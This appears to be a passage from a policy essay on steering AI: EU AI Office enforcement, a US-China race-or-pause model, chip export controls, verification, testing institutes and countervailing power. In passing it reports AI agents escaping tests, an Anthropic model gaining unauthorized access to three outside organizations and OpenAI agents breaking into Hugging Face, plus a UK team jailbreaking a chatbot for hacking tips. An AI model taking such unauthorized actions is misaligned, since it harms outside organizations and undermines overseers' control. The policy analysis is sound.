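The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict or recall them. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

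The office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but a single frontier developer can assign more engineers than that to answer the office's questions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

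*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. The Commission is investigating the Hugging Face attack and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. By early December, the AI Office had not announced a fine or a recall.

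Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents began during tests. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and an agent escaping and attacking another company doesn't fit that description well. The exemption was already in the 2024 law, and the Omnibus left it in place.

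## Can rival states agree to steer AI?

The EU's AI Office can restrict what American and Chinese developers sell in Europe, but it can't stop them from training models they don't sell there. Only their own governments can do that, and each has a reason not to, because if it restrains its developers and its rival doesn't, the rival takes the lead and the world is no safer. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to build superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. It said that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

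This is a good argument against a lone pause. It says less about a joint one.

### When a pause serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The other state then gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so losing is worth nothing when *W* is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. A state that paused never loses control, but one that raced loses control 15% of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is (σ).

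Take two evenly matched states, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. The paper's formulas then give these payoffs for one state:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
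| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is an assurance game. A joint pause can hold once *C* reaches about 1.6, meaning each government thinks losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Neither would pause alone until *C* reached about 8.9.

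This changes if one state leads by enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would then pause even if the other did not once *C* reached about 1.4, but the trailing state would join only at about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

The result depends heavily on the 15% risk. If racing gave the same speed advantage with only a 5% risk, the cutoff for a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. Lowering the prize, *W*, to 0.7 would instead reduce the cutoff to 0.8.

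The cutoff depends just as much on what "pause" means. In the model, someone still safely builds superintelligence after a joint pause, so each state keeps its even chance of winning. Under a lasting moratorium, neither state would win. Assuming a lone racer would then be sure to win, the cutoff would be 2.3 if each government valued the status quo at 0.5, and 5.7 if each thought it no better than a safe defeat.

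The states also choose only once, whereas real governments, like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, could respond to each other or cheat in secret.

The paper then argues that governments' perception of *C* is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. I find this the weakest part, because nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and its allies and is little guide to how Beijing perceives *C*. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.) The model does show that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but it can't be used to determine which row of the table we are in.

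### What an agreement would have to check

Nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so an agreement would have to restrict something measurable during its development. The obvious candidate is the computing power used in a training run. At the speed assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records. But if the cost of a given capability fell tenfold in a year, as Ball estimated, the same result would soon take 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and the site would look like any other data center. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit on computing power.

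| What the agreement needs | Possible now | Needs something new |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | A cap on operations per training run | A measure of capability that also covers later training |
| Information about chips | Sales records from a few makers, customs data, counts at declared sites | Tracking devices that both sides trust, and a way to find chips already smuggled |
| Information about training runs | Satellite images, power use, visits by inspectors | Proof of what a chip computed that doesn't reveal the model |
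| A response to violations | Cutting off chips, machines and maintenance | Agreement on who decides that a violation occurred |
| A reason to stay in | Trade, shared safety research | Confidence that the rival is staying in too |

The hardest technical item is proving what a chip computed. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model while it trains. The developer would give a log of the training to inspectors, who would rerun a few randomly chosen segments to check that the logged training leads from one snapshot to the next. This works only if nobody can tamper with the chips, inspectors know about all of them, and the rerun happens on a computer that neither side can use to steal the model. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing outputs, as it does when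 serving customers.

Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter a state from racing. In the first row of the table of payoffs, a state gains only 0.07 by racing against a rival that pauses, so a small penalty would stop it even if inspectors missed half of all violations. But the penalty has to come before the violator finishes the system, since a state that had won the race might no longer care about sanctions.

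### What governments have put in writing

The diplomatic record contains a lot of statements and no obligation to slow down or accept inspectors.

| Meeting | In writing | Known only from what officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI | |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, and 16 companies made voluntary commitments | |
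| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive AI, without the US and the UK | |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration | |
| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing signed on AI | They discussed guardrails |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | Both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | |
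| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | No text on military AI | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The AI summits became broader as they moved away from catastrophic risk. China signed the declaration at Bletchley. In Paris, the US refused to sign a text that China accepted. Both countries could endorse the New Delhi declaration partly because it committed them to so little.

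The United Nations set up two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, loosely modeled on the panel that reports on climate change. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Their mandate excludes military AI, and neither can bind anyone. Before the Geneva meeting, the foundation president Katy Knight argued in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that observers should judge the meeting by whether it left lasting ways to share knowledge and test models, not by its final declaration. She wrote that governments currently rely on information from the companies they want to govern, and that poorer countries have little part in designing the rules. The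 scientific panel could help with the first problem, but without access to unreleased models it will mostly summarize what developers publish.

The US and China have gone slightly further with each other. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that their talks earlier in the year ended with nothing signed. After Xi's state visit in September, both governments published lists of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet has the same two items, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", which the Chinese list does not, and says both leaders agreed to use that term.

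Neither government has explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The US had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would have met that standard.

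Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could matter more than the channel, because shared tests are a first step toward agreeing on limits. Knowing how the other side tests its models would also help each government judge whether its rival takes the danger seriously.

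Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments did include that in their written accounts.

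Washington has also openly set a limit on talks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That would presumably rule out an agreement with inspectors.

### Nvidia and the chip controls

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, and the US already restricts their export. These export controls are therefore a useful test of how a company behaves when a government tries to manage AI hardware.

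The Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. That July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president, the administration reversed course, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, this time for 25%.

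The same month, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it and the White House backed the lobbying, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Huang argues for selling American chips to Chinese developers because they would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve. He says that developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for Nvidia's platform, which leaves the US with influence over AI built in China. He adds that revenue from China pays for research on the next American chip.

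This argument has some merit, even if it also serves profit. Building software for a new kind of chip is slow and expensive, so Chinese developers who already use Nvidia's have a reason to stay. But dependence gives Washington influence only if it is prepared to stop the sales, and Nvidia has opposed most attempts to do so. Beijing was also pursuing its own chips well before 2022, and its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 when the US offered it again. In September 2026, Stan reported that sales of licensed chips were still stalled. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia computing power outside China in November because they feared new restrictions, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet an adequate replacement.

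Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. With that much at stake, Nvidia would probably make the same argument whether or not it was true, so the argument should be judged on the evidence, which is mixed at best. Besides taking a share of the revenue, the US could make chip sales conditional on inspectors seeing how buyers use the chips. Nvidia would then profit from verification. The 2025 deals gave American inspectors no such access.

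Nvidia's standing in Congress collapsed in November 2026. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspect of helping to divert chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing denies American allegations that she is a spy. Nvidia soon reinstated him after Trump vouched for him (Nash 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). On December 3 he told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it.

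Lawmakers were pressing four bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad.

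By December 9, the House's final version of the defense bill included the first three, The Business Times reported. The scandal gave supporters an opening, but they had already spent months preparing the bills. This fits Culpepper's theory, since Nvidia won in 2025, when few voters had heard of the GAIN AI Act, but was losing once its chief executive was on the evening news.

The Chip Security Act could also help with a future agreement, since inspectors need to know where chips are. But Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a tracker that only the US government controls. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia has also campaigned against building remote kill switches into chips.

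In Roussel and colleagues' model, export controls widen the US lead, which makes it safer for the US to pause but gives China more reason to refuse.

### China's own export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese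 AI* (2026).

The draft means that both governments are now building offices that license AI exports and keep records of them, though it doesn't limit what Chinese companies may build. An agreement could use those records, but each government created them to keep technology from the other, so each would have to decide to share records it now guards.

### Is rivalry a constraint or an excuse?

Some governments would compete over AI even if no company encouraged them to. Congress is prepared to cost the world's largest chipmaker billions of dollars in sales to hold China back. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, warned that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In the model's terms, he believes *W* is close to 1, and he was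 using that belief to argue against a company. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Companies use the same rivalry to argue against rules they dislike. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition from China when it asked the White House to override state AI laws and to protect its use of copyrighted material for training. Leading the Future's ad for Chris Gober also appealed to the rivalry with China. Nvidia has argued that America must win the AI race while asking to sell chips to China.

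The strength of rivalry as an objection to a rule depends on how much the rule would slow developers down. A six-month pause by one country could change who leads, but a requirement to report serious incidents within 15 days could not, and protecting models against theft would help the country that required it. China also regulates its own developers, who have had to register public chatbots with the authorities since 2023, though those rules deal more with political content than with loss of control. Rivalry is therefore a serious objection to pausing alone but a weak one to most of the bills that companies have fought in Sacramento, Albany and Washington.

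### What everyone else can do

Most countries have no frontier developer, but several control something that frontier developers need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes most of the specialized memory that AI chips use. Scott complained that Chinese developers were reaching American chips through data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so those governments could see much of what an inspector would want to know. Large markets such as the EU also have leverage.

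That leverage is hard to use. The Dutch government could in theory refuse to license ASML's machines until both powers accepted inspections. But ASML gets a crucial part, the light source, from a factory in San Diego, and the Netherlands depends on the US for its defense. It has generally followed Washington's lead on exports to China, and the MATCH Act is an attempt to make it go further. Taiwan depends even more on American protection.

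Countries that host data centers also face a collective action problem. If Malaysia alone made operators report who rents their chips, some operators would move to Thailand. They would have fewer places to go if several host countries adopted the rule together, and the US and China would each learn something about the other that they couldn't easily find out alone.

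## Which institutional conditions make steering possible?

If Malaysia and its neighbors made data centers report who rents their chips, the rule would achieve little unless somebody checked the reports and punished false ones. The inspectors would need to understand the technology and be independent of the operators. Somebody would also have to push governments to adopt the rule, and later governments would have to keep it. Most attempts to steer AI depend on the same six conditions: independent information, public technical capacity, protection from capture, broad coalitions, credible enforcement, and rules that last but can be revised.

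### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place, but pilots at other airlines never heard about it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such near misses to NASA, which removes their names and warns everyone else. NASA can't order changes. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly. Flying has become far safer since then, although better aircraft and training also contributed.

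An AI agent that escapes a test without hurting anyone is a near miss. California, New York and the EU require developers to report some incidents, but California's definition of an incident can leave out near misses like this. In October 2026 the British government promised to look at how people could identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

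A company that might face a lawsuit over an incident has a reason to classify it as minor. Aviation regulators reduced this problem by waiving some penalties in exchange for information. Pilots still have a reason to be careful under this arrangement because their own lives are at risk in a crash. AI developers usually don't face that risk, so regulators should be warier of offering them the same terms.

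Whistleblowers can reveal what a company chose not to report. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

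Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. But an AI researcher may be worried about a danger that breaks no law, and a rule that covers only violations would not protect them for reporting it. California's SB 53 also covers reports of some serious dangers, but only by certain employees.

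### Officials who can test a model themselves

A regulator that receives a safety report needs someone who can tell whether it is correct. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. DSIT, the technology ministry it belongs to, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

There is some evidence that this helps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how a team at the institute, by its own account, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems. This is good evidence that the testers find real flaws, but weaker evidence that the models are safe afterward.

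The institute cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it. The stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration reversed its decision in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) counts 17 days without access and concludes that the institute can't take its privileges for granted.

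Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the British government then proposed a legal clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also called for change in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including no legal access to models and no power to halt a deployment. A statute would help, but an American company might still obey Washington if the two governments disagreed. Britain's main leverage would be access to its market.

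The American testing center is weaker than the British institute. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). (An earlier figure was $15 million.) It hired and fired a director within days in April, lost the next one after a few months, and has stopped publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check whether companies were following it.

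The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

| Institution | Can it compel disclosure? | Can it compel action? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| US testing center | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal of a model |
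| California, under SB 53 | Yes, for safety frameworks and some incidents | It can sue, but not block a release |
| Private auditors | Only what their contracts allow | No |
| Citizens' assemblies | No | No |
| Courts | Yes, during a lawsuit | Yes |

Public computers can make outside researchers less dependent on companies. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would occupy all of them for almost a year and a half. Researchers can therefore use Isambard-AI to study models but not to compete with frontier developers, and they can study a closed model on it only if the developer shares the model.

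### Who inspects the inspectors?

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the accountants who audit public companies. The audited companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so no company can punish it by taking its business elsewhere. Some countries refused to let the inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

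The board had its own problem with capture. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A waiting period before inspectors can join the firms they inspect would make this harder, though it would also make inspection jobs less attractive to people with rare skills.

AI auditors have no comparable supervisor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's national accreditation service certify them, using requirements that the AI Security Institute would help write. The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which makes it cheaper to start an auditing firm. More firms would make the government less dependent on any one of them, but firms that all used the same software might overlook the same dangers. Certification also wouldn't remove the kind of conflict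 of interest found in the Gujarat pollution audits, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

Politicians can compromise a testing body too. In the ABC News story, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked officials at the American center to report to it informally. Critics fear that the center will mute its findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money, and both could happen. A legal duty to publish test results, except for details that would help an attacker, would make political interference easier to spot.

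Advisory bodies also need some protection. In November, the forum that advises the EU on the AI Act elected one chair from a civil liberties group and one from an AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Sharing the chair prevents industry from setting the agenda alone, but it doesn't give civic groups more staff to prepare for meetings.

### Coalitions and citizens' assemblies

Olson's problem is easier to solve when organizations that already exist for other reasons join forces. Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* describes how, before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, British groups representing children, bereaved parents, abuse survivors and fraud victims all demanded that internet platforms have a duty of care. Each group could campaign about its own concern while asking for the same law. The evidence that joining forces was decisive is one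 workshop participant's judgment, so it deserves only moderate weight.

People at the same workshop in November 2024 could not name an equivalent demand for AI. Opponents of data centers have since found one, but "independent tests before release" is nearly as easy to explain and would address more of the danger. A coalition can still split over the details, such as whether the rule should cover open models.

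Citizens' assemblies could help people agree on a demand. Organizers choose members by lot, adjust the selection so the group resembles the population, and give members time to question experts. Belgium convened 60 people to discuss AI in 2024. That year Taiwan held an online assembly of about 450 people on deceptive internet content, and the government soon passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

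Governments can ignore an assembly, however. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate convention "without filter". Its 150 members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Anyone can contribute to an open consultation, so people with strong opinions are overrepresented. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, report more than 11,000 contributions to two consultations before the Paris AI summit. They argue that bringing new players into a game can move it away from a bad equilibrium. But this works only if the new players can change somebody's payoff, for instance by suing, striking or voting. The contributions did not stop the United States and Britain from rejecting the summit's declaration.

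### Making a penalty believable

Suppose skipping a required test saves a developer $50 million and the fine is $200 million. If inspectors catch half of all violations and the regulator fines half of those caught, the expected fine is also $50 million, so the developer gains nothing on average by cheating. If either chance falls to zero, so does the expected fine, however high the other chance is.

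The EU's AI Office may be able to change a developer's behavior without fining it. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a developer can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and that the European Commission can make those commitments legally binding.

The Commission has already used binding commitments under its law on online platforms. In April 2024 it opened a case about a TikTok app that paid people to watch videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the reward program from the EU permanently, and the Commission closed the case after 105 days. The contested case against Musk's X took much longer, with proceedings opening in December 2023 and a €120 million fine following two years later. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in two years, so binding commitments may be more useful for AI, even if no one is punished.

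Talks could become a substitute for enforcement. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. A developer has little reason to concede anything in a dialogue unless it expects a formal case to follow. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times its current safety staff.

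### Rules that last but can change

If each new government had a 30% chance of repealing a rule, the rule would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving three changes of government. Companies might wait for its repeal instead of complying. Making the rule permanent would not solve this commitment problem, because a fixed computing threshold soon goes out of date.

The Montreal Protocol has a good procedure for tightening its limits. Members try to agree unanimously on stricter limits for chemicals the treaty already covers, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the new limit binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. In 1990, members used the easier procedure to agree to phase out CFCs completely.

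Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can update the computing threshold unless Parliament or national governments object. California's legislators took the equivalent power away from their attorney general. But a power to revise rules can also be used to loosen them, and repeated delays can leave a law without effect even if nobody repeals it. One solution is to let a regulator tighten a rule quickly but require a legislative vote to loosen it. Regulators would then need to be cautious, because overly strict rules would be harder to undo. The rules on recombinant DNA, for example, would have done much more harm if scientists had been unable to get them relaxed.

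Institutions need some permanence too. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the American testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could still neglect the center but could not simply close it.

### Do Ostrom's principles fit AI?

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight design principles shared by the arrangements that lasted.

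| Principle | How well it fits AI |
|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries:** everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | Poorly. Anyone can copy an open model, and its effects cross borders |
| **Local fit:** rules suit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | Well for uses in hospitals or schools, poorly for a catastrophic risk |
| **Participation:** most people affected by the rules can help change them | Poorly. Most people affected can't vote where the developers are |
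| **Monitoring:** monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Partly. Public testers answer to voters but depend on developers for access |
| **Graduated sanctions:** penalties start small and grow with repetition | Well for late reports, badly for a mistake that nobody can undo |
| **Conflict resolution:** disputes get quick, cheap hearings | Partly within countries, hardly at all between them |
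| **Right to organize:** higher authorities let users make their own rules | Uncertain, as the dispute over state AI laws shows |
| **Nested levels:** large systems have several layers of organization | Well. Hospitals, states and treaties can handle different problems |

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of communities managing natural resources and found that the evidence mostly supported Elinor Ostrom's design principles. But most of the cases involved identifiable users who depended on the resource, so they provide little evidence about whether the principles apply to software.

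The worst mismatch is in power. A farmer who takes too much water this year may need a neighbor's help next year, and the neighbor can see the canal. An AI developer doesn't need the cooperation of most of the people it puts at risk, and they can't see what it is training. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) summarizes Ostrom's lesson as the need for rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution. Each of these depends on a group that can exclude or punish a member.

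Ostrom herself was cautious about scale. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four colleagues warned that global problems involve more participants and faster change, that solving them usually requires every country's consent, and that we have only one planet to experiment on. These warnings apply to AI at least as well as to the climate.

### Several authorities or one?

Ostrom later argued that cities, regions and countries should cut greenhouse emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty. One reason to have several overlapping authorities is that each can catch what the others miss. If three independent bodies each miss 40% of dangerous flaws, only 6.4% will get past all three. If all three rely on the same document from the developer, 40% could still get past them. Overlapping authorities therefore need separate sources of information, and companies pay for the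 duplication.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* defends overlapping authorities but attacks a more radical proposal to give control of AI to the communities it affects and replace large models with small, community-owned ones. The essay asks who would count as the community and how the community would keep activists and professionals from dominating its meetings. It also argues that somebody would have to fund the computers, set standards and settle disputes between communities, and that voluntary agreement could not do this.

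The objection about activists is strong against open meetings but weaker against citizens' assemblies, because organizers choose the members by lot. The essay also objects that small models would sacrifice public goods such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold is an odd example, since it is itself a fairly small, specialized model. The objection about coordination is stronger, because a village can decide how its school uses AI but can't stop a laboratory elsewhere from training a dangerous model.

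As an alternative, a Cosmos Institute essay proposes that professional bodies, insurers and public buyers each set their own conditions for AI use. A medical board could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members think unsafe, without waiting for a legislature. But professions have their own interests, and one reader replied that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe when they mean that it threatens their jobs. The essay concedes that no number of such bodies can break up the concentration of frontier development, and that states must handle thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Overlapping authorities can therefore do much to steer how people use AI, but little to control how fast it develops.

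### What the Hollywood writers won

Countervailing power is the organized capacity to check a dominant actor. The best example in AI so far is the strike that about 11,500 unionized film and television writers began in May 2023. They had asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The strike lasted 148 days, and 99% of those voting approved the resulting contract.

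Under the contract, software can't count as a writer, so a studio can't use a machine's draft to reduce a person's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't force them to. It must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI.

Olson's theory explains much of this success. The writers' union valued the whole contract at $233 million a year and the studios' offer before the strike at $86 million. The difference is about $12,800 a year per writer, more than 600 times the $20 at stake for each household in the earlier example. The major studios had all agreed to hire under the union's terms, so they could not easily replace the strikers. Actors began their own strike in July, which stopped most of the remaining productions.

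The writers' contract with the studios did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and it did not guarantee anyone work. Television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mainly because of the strike and studios' cuts after the streaming boom. The contract expired in May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over AI again within three years.

Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and a customer service agent whose employer can move the work abroad has much less leverage than a screenwriter. Such workers can still model their demands on the screenwriters'. A rule that an employer must disclose its use of AI, or that a person must answer for a decision, is easier to understand and check than a general promise to use AI responsibly.

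Workers who can't halt production will usually need the state's help to bargain over AI. In 2024, California raised the minimum wage for about half a million fast-food workers, few of them in unions, and created a council with seats for workers and employers to set later increases. Workers and employers could use a similar council to bargain over AI for a whole industry. But politicians can refuse to help. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

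### Employees, insurers, courts and rivals

AI researchers have leverage because they are hard to replace. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, the company let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, the CEO, and he was back within five days. Employees can therefore overrule a company's leaders, but at OpenAI they overruled the board whose job was to supervise the CEO. Researchers' leverage will shrink if AI takes over more of the research.

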